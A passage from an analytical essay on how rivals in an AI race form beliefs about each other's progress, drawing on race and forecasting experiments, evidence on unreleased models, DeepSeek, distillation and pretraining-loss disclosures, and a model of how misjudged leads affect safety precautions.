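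In another 30 pairs, one player began with a visible head start of half a weapon. Strikes occurred in 21 of these pairs, 15 of them when the gap was only half a weapon. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half weapons. A narrow lead is also most dangerous in the open races of Armstrong and colleagues, but for a different reason. In the experiment, the leader may strike because it fears that the rival will soon overtake it. Another 26 pairs had the same head start but could agree each round to split seven dollars, which was more than their ordinary earnings combined. If they failed to agree, each player kept its ordinary earnings. Strikes occurred in only seven of these pairs, probably because a player who struck gave up future gains from these bargains.

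### Asking players what they believe

Asking players to state their beliefs makes it easier to judge whether they overestimate their rivals. In a contest experiment in Munich, 422 people, mostly students, stated their beliefs about their opponent each time they chose an investment. Two players competed for a prize of 450 points, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total investment. Each stage had a one in three chance of settling the contest. Otherwise, the players saw what their opponent had invested and moved on to a new opponent, for up to five stages. Everyone played this contest 15 times.

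People who invested a lot expected others to do the same. In the early contests, heavy investors expected about 26 points more from their opponents than light investors did, a large difference given that the equilibrium investment for players who care only about money is 37.5 points. Both groups lowered their estimates as they met more opponents, and their forecasts quickly became more accurate. Even in the last contests, people's expectations partly reflected their own behaviour.

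Players' estimates were too high at first, but investment did not fall as the estimates came down. Light investors raised their investment from stage to stage, while heavy investors did not. This fits the hump-shaped reply, in which a side that invests less than its rival responds to a lower estimate by investing more.

In some sessions, players could take a fixed payment and leave after the first stage. Average investment then rose by 23 per cent in the later stages, mainly because players who invested less were more likely to leave, so the rise could be mistaken for escalation among those who stayed. Players whose first opponent had invested more than they expected were also more likely to leave.

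The Munich players learned about people in general, because they met a new opponent at each stage. Tingley and Wang (2010), in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, studied how 96 students revised their beliefs about a particular rival's hidden strength. In their game, the first player decides whether to challenge the second, who can resist or give way. If the second player resists, the first can fight or back down at a cost. A player's strength is how much it would gain or lose from a fight, which only that player knows. Strength averages zero across all players, so zero is the right estimate before anyone has moved.

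After each move, the students estimated the rival's strength, and they earned more for more accurate estimates. The table compares their average estimate after each move with the true average strength of the rivals who made it, first when backing down meant a large loss and then when it meant a small one.

| What the rival did | True strength (expensive) | Estimate (expensive) | True strength (cheap) | Estimate (cheap) |
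|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Did not challenge | −1.87 | −1.44 | −1.80 | −1.16 |
| Resisted | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Gave way | −1.88 | −1.36 | −1.93 | −1.19 |

The students moved their estimates in the right direction, but usually not far enough. Except after a challenge, they went between 62 and 77 per cent of the way from zero to the true average. After a challenge, they went at least the whole way, and slightly too far when the penalty for backing down was small. They did not lower their estimates enough after a rival showed weakness, so they overestimated rivals who had held back. If governments do the same, a rival's restraint will reassure them less than it should.

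An adaptive forecaster with a gain of about 0.7 would produce an average like this, but the average could also arise if few students forecast that way. When a rival gave way, about a third of the estimates stayed at exactly zero. The other two thirds must then have averaged about −2.0 when the penalty for backing down was high and −1.8 when it was low, close to the true values. Many students apparently ignored the move, while the rest interpreted it about correctly on average.

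### Which forecasting rules people use

In Tingley and Wang's game the rival's strength is fixed, so the students never had to forecast growth. Price-forecasting experiments are more informative about how people do that. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) reports the experiment with 78 participants in Amsterdam that Anufriev and colleagues later analysed. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the forecasts of the other five people in their group.

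In the groups where higher forecasts raised the price, participants agreed quickly, but on the wrong price. By the fourth period, most members of a typical group were forecasting within 5 per cent of the actual price, while groups where higher forecasts lowered the price took until the eighth. The price in the faster groups kept drifting around its equilibrium, but participants still earned close to the maximum because it moved to roughly where they expected. Accurate forecasts in a race likewise don't prove that investment is near its equilibrium.

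Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues then estimated each participant's forecasting rule in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). Colucci and Valori quote the main findings in *A model of expectations* (2014). In markets where higher forecasts raised the price, participants tended to start from a weighted average of the last price and their own last forecast (the adaptive rule), then add the recent trend. In markets where higher forecasts lowered the price, they typically forecast something between the last price and the equilibrium.

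People therefore do not seem to use one fixed rule in every situation. Anufriev and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people switch between adaptive and trend-following rules, depending on which has recently forecast better. While prices climb steadily, trend-following forecasts well, so more people adopt it. It would also forecast well in a race where both sides are building up, until one of them slowed down.

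Individual errors cancelled out in the average less here than Muth argued they would. Heemeijer and colleagues split the squared errors into disagreement within each group and error shared by the whole group. The shared part averaged more than 60 per cent, even though the six participants in each group could not see each other's forecasts. This figure overstates how much the participants had in common, because part of the shared error comes from small, unpredictable shocks that the experimenters added to each price. Still, members of a group often made the same mistake at the same time.

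In experiments of this kind, people also tend to overreact to the latest information, but less so when the market pushes prices back towards equilibrium. These results should be applied to races with some caution, because the participants gave advice but did not invest. The price also followed their average forecast as closely as investment would at a reaction strength of about 0.95, and the reaction strength in most real races is probably much lower.

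### Are officials different from students?

Professionals who judge rivals for a living might do better than students. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced courses at four military colleges. Each judged how likely 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs were to be true, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

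The officials were far too confident. Statements they called 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they called 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. Two thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online. They were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments of current facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

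The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were given. For 280 questions, Friedman gave half of a group one version and the other half its opposite, for example whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The two average probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they came to 110. If officials treat questions about rivals in the same way, they will think a rival more likely to be ahead when asked "Is the rival ahead?" than when asked "Are we ahead?".

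Overconfidence can make a forecaster react either too little or too much to new signals. When the forecaster's uncertainty about the rival and the noise in the signal have equal variances, the best weight for the signal is 0.5. An official who thinks the variance of the existing estimate is a quarter of its true value will give the signal a weight of 0.2, while one who makes the same mistake about the signal's noise will give it 0.8. Friedman's survey did not test which of these errors officials make.

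Quick answers to a survey may also be worse than the considered judgments of an intelligence agency. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. He also cites a study that found 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Training may help too, since officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence did measurably better than those who didn't.

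Officials who took Friedman's survey did no better than ordinary people at judging uncertainty. That gives some reason to expect them to share the students' other habits, but it does not show that they follow trends or underreact to restraint.

### A more direct test

To test directly whether backward-looking beliefs lead rivals to overinvest in a race, an experiment would need to hide the rival's capability, give players noisy signals of it, pay them for reporting their beliefs accurately, and delay the effect of their investments by several rounds. None of the experiments above does all four.

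| Experiment | Hidden capability | Noisy signals | Stated beliefs | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | No | No | Only after the race | No |
| Kassab and Xie | No | No | No | No |
| Abbink and colleagues | Yes, in one version | No signals when hidden | No | Weapons arrive one round later |
| Munich contest | Next opponent's effort | Earlier opponents' efforts | Yes | No |
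| Tingley and Wang | Yes | The rival's moves | Yes | No investment |
| Heemeijer and colleagues | No rival | Past prices | Yes | No investment |

The experimenter would also have to tell players how the rival's capability can change, because they need this to work out the rational forecast. Suppose that a rival has had 10, 20, 30 and 40 units in the first four rounds. In each later round, there is a three in four chance that it keeps growing by 10 units; otherwise its growth falls permanently to 2 units. The table gives the forecasts for round 5 without noise, using an adaptive gain of 0.5, a correct first forecast and θ = 1 for the extrapolative rule.

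| Rule | Forecast | Error if growth continues (50 units) | Error if growth slows (42 units) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 40 | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| Adaptive | 31.3 | −18.8 | −10.8 | −16.8 |
| Extrapolative | 50 | 0 | +8 | +2 |
| Rational | 48 | −2 | +6 | 0 |

A single race cannot show whether a player is using the extrapolative or the rational rule, because both forecast too high when the rival happens to slow down. Over many races, only the rational forecaster's errors average out. The difference between the rules grows when players must invest further ahead. For round 7, the extrapolative rule forecasts 70 units and the rational rule about 60, so a player who extrapolates and has to invest three rounds ahead would make a much larger mistake.

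To measure investment overshoot, the experimenter could show some players the rival's true capability and others only noisy signals, then compare what they invest. Using two human players would complicate the comparison, since Abbink and colleagues found that people behave differently when they know their rival can see their weapons. A computer could therefore play the rival at first, following the same path in both groups. Later experiments could pair human players to test whether one side's mistake leads the other to invest more.

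Race experiments could include officials as well as students. The military colleges in Friedman's survey ran it as part of their regular courses, and in most classes more than 90 per cent of the students took it.

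## How do AI developers and governments judge each other's progress?

In several of the race experiments, players could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were. AI developers can test a competitor's released products against their own, but not its unreleased systems. Governments face the same limit with foreign developers.

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Product releases | What the rival's customers can use today | Stronger systems that the rival keeps to itself |
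| Benchmark scores | How models compare on fixed tasks | Abilities that nobody has written a test for |
| Chips and computing power | How large a model the rival could train | How well it uses its chips |
| Papers, patents and job advertisements | Which methods the rival is working on | Methods it keeps secret |
| Leaks and espionage | Hidden systems and plans | Whether the stolen part is typical of the whole |
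| Figures the rival publishes about itself | Measurements that outsiders can't make | Whatever it prefers not to publish |

Which country a government thinks is ahead can depend on whether it counts research papers or models. The Chinese business outlet Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that China produced 41 per cent of the top papers but that the United States led in models, by 50 to 30.

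Benchmarks compare models more directly. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. But models can become too capable for such tests to measure. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

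### The systems that rivals cannot test

In December 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published some of its internal measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents them and notes that laboratories rarely share such data. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets out the figures, which include three models that Anthropic had not released. The scores below come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

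| Month in 2026 | Best released Claude model | Unreleased model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Epoch AI finds that the best score in the industry has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead of 6.9 points equals about six months of progress. Anthropic's released models improved faster in 2026, gaining 9.5 points between June and November, and at their pace the lead equals a little under four months. A competitor that judged Anthropic by its products in November was therefore about four to six months out of date.

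The hidden lead also grew. A competitor that knew the August figure and assumed the lead would stay the same would have underestimated the November model by 5.7 points. Three observations are too few to show a trend, and a developer may hold a model back because of cost, safety tests, secrecy or other reasons. But a rational forecaster would have to estimate this lead as well as the rival's visible progress, with almost no data on the lead.

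OpenAI also had a stronger model in November than the one it was selling. Even METR, which has had access to some of Anthropic's internal evidence, can share only part of what it learns. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

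### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released its first such model, o1, only four months earlier, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and on 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its market value.

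People who were alarmed believed that Chinese developers had almost caught up, and for very little money. The belief about money came from DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek had said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with American companies' entire budgets.

Suppose two developers each spend 100 million dollars on a model, 95 million on experiments and 5 million on the final run. If one publishes the cost of its final run and the other publishes its whole budget, the first looks 20 times as efficient as the second, though they are equally efficient.

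A fairer comparison appeared within weeks. In March 2025 the programmer Willison (2025) quoted a writer who had heard from Anthropic that its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, that was about five times as much as DeepSeek's final training run. The gap is substantial but much smaller than the one that frightened investors, and Anthropic may have included costs that DeepSeek left out.

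Later tests also weakened the belief that DeepSeek had caught up. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the American models did better on nearly all of them, most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models cost more to use, though this does not show what they cost to train. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

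These tests show that DeepSeek did not keep pace with the frontier in the months after January, so anyone who had extrapolated from its leap would have overestimated it. They can't show how close DeepSeek was in January, because the American models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which came out months after R1.

Investment that the scare caused is harder to find. Microsoft announced about 80 billion dollars of data-centre spending on 3 January, before R1 was released. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to 500 billion dollars on data centres, the day after R1's release, and can't have designed it in a day. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a budget of about 75 billion dollars on 4 February, after the scare, but companies prepare such budgets over months.

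The timing also makes it hard to attribute American policy to R1. President Donald Trump cancelled the previous government's safety-reporting rules on taking office, and a few days later ordered a review of policies that might hold back AI. He did both before the markets fell. The government's AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", came six months later. R1 may have strengthened the case for the plan, but policy was already moving in that direction.

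The clearest reaction was small. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it. The episode therefore shows two of the signs of an overshooting race listed earlier, a biased signal (the cost figure) and a belief that rose sharply after one release. It does not show that orders rose with the belief. McNamara's missile programme is weak evidence in the same way, since he too ordered weapons for several reasons at once.

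### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI has continued to test Chinese models as they appear. It judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. Other estimates come from Epoch AI and from *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001's personal notes on published scores. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with models that their developers keep closed. That differs somewhat from comparing Chinese and American models, though many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

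| Period | Estimate by | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese models 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models 3 months behind closed ones |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
| April 2026 | Stanford, in Caixin Global | Best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart |
| January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models 4 months behind closed ones |
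| Mid-2026 | tomwong001 | Chinese models 6 to 9 months behind |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at its release, but behind the American frontier |

The estimates in months changed little and gradually, but results differed widely between methods. In April 2026, a reader would have concluded from the Stanford figure that China had almost caught up, and from CAISI's that it was most of a year behind.

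The percentage gap between two scores depends on where the scale starts. tomwong001's notes use Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, and put the best American model at about 1,250 and the best Chinese one at about 800. The 450-point gap is 36 per cent of the American score. If every score were 10,000 points higher, the same gap would be 4 per cent. Under the usual chess formula, the stronger model would win about 93 per cent of the time in either case.

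CAISI is part of a government that wants the United States to lead, so it might prefer tests on which American models do well. A large bias of that kind is less likely because Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months is close to CAISI's eight.

A gap that is steady on average can look as if it is closing. As scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, developers release models at intervals, so the size of the gap depends on how one defines it. Suppose that the American frontier improves steadily, and that every four months a Chinese developer releases a model equal to the American frontier of five months before. The gap grows from five months to nine between releases and drops back to five with each new model, so its average stays at seven months.

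A forecaster who measures the gap just before a release and again on the day will see it fall from nine months to five. An extrapolative forecaster will project that change and expect a gap of one month next time, and parity soon after. People also pay most attention on release days, when the developer's own figures are fresh. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. That was an impressive result against recent American models, but Moonshot chose the benchmarks.

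All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If American developers hold back systems that are four to six months ahead of their products, and Chinese developers release their best work at once, a measured gap of eight months means a true gap of 12 to 14 months. If both sides hold back equally, the true gap is still eight months. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth.

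### Does China's progress depend on American models?

The dispute about the gap is partly about how Chinese developers keep up. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents, job advertisements and government records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

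One of the papers describes how, in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They paid for each difficult answer once and could then reuse it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is what attracts developers who are short of computing power.

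An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official has a reason to stress copying because it supports tighter restrictions, while people close to the developers have a reason to stress the developers' skill.

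There is good evidence that the copying happens. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. Anthropic has traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. This evidence does not show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without copying. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 also show little narrowing of the gap for copying to explain, although the gap may have been wider earlier.

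If American developers managed to block copying, it would become clearer how much copying matters. The lag should then grow if the official is right, and hardly change if the developers' acquaintances are right. Borrowing also goes the other way. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models.

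If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones with a delay of seven months, the past growth of Chinese models is a poor guide to what they would do alone. A follower that learns from the leader's answers slows down when the leader does, so growing as fast as the leaders is weak evidence that Chinese models will one day pull ahead. Their past growth is better evidence of what comes next if Chinese developers mostly rely on their own methods.

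The American government has acted on its fear of Chinese progress mainly through export controls on chips. On 16 November 2026 it announced that it would tighten them further. Reuters suggests that distillation could weaken these controls, since a developer can partly make up for missing chips by training on the answers of a rival's model.

### Guessing how much computing power a rival used

Outsiders often judge a developer by the computing power it uses, which they estimate from chip purchases, prices and the speed of its products. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people generally overestimate how much computing power Anthropic needs. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and some took far fewer.

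Within a day, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, halved his guess of how much hardware Anthropic had used to train its Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000 (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). He also lowered his estimate of the models' size by about a third. Correcting in one step is reasonable when the signal comes from the only party that knows the answer. Nesov added that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more.

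Overestimating a rival's computing power can lead to underestimating its efficiency. Outsiders could test the Claude models and knew roughly how good they were. If they thought a model of that quality took four times as many operations as it did, they underestimated Anthropic's efficiency by a factor of four. They would then also underestimate any other developer that had few chips but similar methods. A government that relies on chip controls could make this mistake and expect a rival with a quarter of the chips to stay behind for longer than it will.

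McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any training run, though it would still need a lot of computing power for experiments. Laws in California and New York use that threshold to define frontier models, so they might miss some of the strongest ones. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵.

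Anthropic judges its competitors with no better information than they have about it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to McCandlish, the company can't see other developers' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. It may be right, but every developer knows its own improvements and few of its competitors', so each could believe it is the most efficient.

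### A break in OpenAI's trend

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its pretraining loss, which is normally secret. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety standards were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded with similar figures for Anthropic.

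Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

A competitor that knew the old trend exactly and projected it from February to November would have expected the loss to fall by 0.017. On the fitted line it fell by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. If the competitor had instead received a correct figure every three months and corrected half of its error about the rate of improvement each time, its forecasts for the three quarters would still have added up to only half of the actual fall.

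The table uses OpenAI's loss figures and Epoch's capability scores, as reported by 机器之心, and the two measures often disagree. Real competitors were worse off because OpenAI published nothing until the nine months were over, though they could test its products.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
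| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models had almost the same loss. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A rival who saw only the loss figures would have missed some of OpenAI's fastest progress.

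The figures are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's loss, measured on its own code, fell from about 0.9 to 0.73, while Anthropic's fell from 0.31 to 0.23 on a different measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could manipulate the measure. A competitor can learn only how fast each company is improving by its own standard, and even that depends on what the company discloses. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.013 counting only released models, and by 0.025 including the unreleased one.

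Observers disagree about whether a well-informed forecaster could have predicted OpenAI's break. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that much of it fits what was publicly known. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, a forecaster who understood OpenAI's situation would have expected a jump, but one who extrapolated the loss curve would have missed it. However, gw made this argument after seeing the data, which is much easier than predicting the jump beforehand. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the break comes partly from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that OpenAI used little test data.

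A competitor's forecast should depend on why OpenAI's progress sped up. If OpenAI has used up a backlog of ideas, its progress may fall back to the old rate. A competitor that projects the new rate for two years would then make the error described earlier for a rival that slows down, expecting loss to fall by 0.31 and seeing it fall by 0.04.

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the new rate of progress may last or rise further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for such an acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

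nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a less dramatic reading of the capability scores. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The industry did not double its pace twice. Each company may have made one change at a different time. If so, someone who had watched OpenAI could have forecast Anthropic's acceleration better than someone who had studied only Anthropic's own record.

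### Does rhetoric inflate the race?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, think that people in Washington exaggerate the race itself. They quote the AI Action Plan's goal of "global dominance" and defence secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. Senators from both parties and industry lobbyists also cite the race with China, often to argue against regulation at home.

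Arbel and Tokson argue that no developer can permanently win the AI race, because competitors catch up by reading papers, hiring researchers, copying products and stealing secrets. Customers can switch easily between models, so the leader can't expect a lasting monopoly. Arbel and Tokson also think that a leader who speeds up makes its competitors speed up too. For example, OpenAI hardly explained how o1 worked, but releasing it showed competitors that the method was worth pursuing.

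How far a constant time lag weakens the case for racing depends on whether a lead in time or a lead in capability matters. Suppose a follower always stays seven months behind. If the leader's capability score rises by 14 points a year, it is about 8 points ahead. If the leader doubles its speed, it is still seven months ahead but leads by about 16 points. A company whose customers want the best model available, or a military that fears a particular new weapon, may find the larger lead valuable even though the follower reaches each level just as soon after the leader.

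The professors concede that AI self-improvement could make a lead last, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. They wrote in May 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic published figures showing how quickly their models were improving. Those figures make rapid self-improvement more plausible but don't show that a follower would fall permanently behind.

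Their most important claim about beliefs is that talk of a race can create one. If each government takes the other's investment as proof of hostile aims, it invests more, and the other takes that as proof too. This can happen even when both governments judge each other's current technology correctly. In Kydd's model, it is enough for each side to underestimate how often a country that wants security builds up out of fear.

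The opposite worry is that rivals underestimate each other because they are used to slower progress. OpenAI's loss, Anthropic's unreleased models and faster growth in capability scores all support this. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Forecasters who correct themselves slowly will keep underestimating progress as long as it keeps accelerating.

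A government can exaggerate what a rival wants, because politicians repeat the language of a race, and at the same time underestimate what the rival can build, because its experts project an outdated trend. Correcting only the capability estimate would make it more frightened, while a more accurate view of the rival's aims alone would leave it unprepared for how fast the technology moves.

### Fear of rivals or hope of profit

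It is easy to read beliefs into what companies and governments do. Only some of the beliefs in these episodes are on record.

| Belief | How we know of it | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is in a race for global dominance | Documented in the AI Action Plan | Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a finish line |
| Copying is the main reason China narrowed the gap | Documented, from one unnamed official | Disputed |
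| Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100 chips to train | Documented, from one analyst | The analyst halved it |
| Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors | Documented, from McCandlish | Nobody outside can check |
| o1 led competitors to redirect their research | Inferred, partly from R1's arrival four months later | DeepSeek may have started earlier |
| Meta feared DeepSeek | Inferred from reports of its engineering teams | A company eager to cut its costs would have done the same |

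Motives for investment are even harder to identify, because a competitor's strong release gives a company two reasons to spend more. It shows both that the competitor is ahead and that the technology works and may attract paying customers. Soviet missile tests gave American generals no such commercial reason to build more missiles.

Separating the two motives, fear of rivals and hope of profit, would require news that affects only one of them. A competitor's purchase of more chips should raise fear but reveal little about demand, while a rise in customer spending should raise every company's hopes of profit. The DeepSeek scare comes close to such a test, since a cheap model that anyone could download made the competition look stronger and also threatened American companies' prices. Those companies did not cut their budgets, as we would expect if fear drove their spending, but they may simply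 have kept believing in demand.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 puts the market value of its Chinese developer, Z.ai, at 65 billion dollars in July 2026, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. Shareholders who pay that price expect the company to grow and make a profit, whatever they think of its American rivals. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on the biggest models is the best way to win customers. If that doubt is justified, either something other than profit drives part of the spending, or companies have misjudged where the profit lies.

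Developers that overestimate the profit can over-invest even if they judge their rivals correctly. In the earlier contest, two equal sides competed for a prize worth 100, and each correctly put in 25. If both believe the prize is worth 200, each puts in 50 and correctly predicts that the other will do the same. Because the prize is still worth only 100, each breaks even on average instead of gaining 25. An outsider might attribute the doubled spending to fear of the rival, but better information about the rival would not reduce it.

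Companies don't always speed up when a competitor does. On 30 November 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its accelerating curve, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. One short delay is weak evidence of how strongly Anthropic usually reacts to OpenAI, and Anthropic already had an unreleased model well ahead of its products.

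## Would better information about rivals make an AI race safer?

The further ahead a company believes it is, the less it expects to lose from a delay like Anthropic's. A developer that wrongly thinks a competitor is about to overtake it will be reluctant to pause, and one that wrongly thinks it is a year ahead may lose its lead by taking time to be careful. Better information would correct both mistakes, but it would also show close rivals that they are close, which can make them more reckless.

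### When a leader misjudges its lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of open races, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Suppose the leader divides a mistaken estimate of its lead by e, while the laggard knows the true gap and can see how careful the leader is being. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyse this case, so the numbers below are an illustration based on their formula.

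If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, and its AI then works with a probability of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is the better choice when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which is the same as s > Δ/e. A leader that underestimates its lead chooses less than Δ/e, so the laggard leaves it alone. A leader that overestimates its lead chooses more, and the laggard undercuts it. In the table the true lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8.

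| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Laggard's response | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Lets the leader win | 75% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.5 | Lets the leader win | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | Wins with just under 0.225 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | Wins with just under 0.35 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 1 | Wins with just under 0.6 | 40% |

A leader that wrongly thinks its rival is close cuts its precautions needlessly, since it would have won at 0.5 anyway. A leader that underestimates its rival stays careful but loses to a less careful team. Underestimating the rival slightly is worse than underestimating it greatly, because the laggard has to drop most of its precautions to pass a leader that is only slightly too careful. If the leader believes it is 0.8 ahead, the race is even safer than it would be with correct beliefs.

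The result also depends on what the laggard can see. In the earlier calculation, a leader that believed it was 0.6 ahead faced a 90 per cent chance of disaster, because the laggard assumed that the leader had judged the gap correctly and so cut its own safety to 0.1. Here the laggard sees that it can win with a safety level of 0.35.

A leader that corrects its beliefs slowly will underestimate a laggard that is speeding up, which puts the leader in the lower rows of the table. A leader that expects a laggard's past growth to continue after the laggard has slowed down will overestimate it and belongs in the first row.

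Correcting a mistaken belief can also make disaster more likely. Suppose the true lead is 0.1 but the leader believes it is 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard wins with a level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader learns the truth, it cuts its safety level to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 88 per cent. Luck would soften this effect, as it does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

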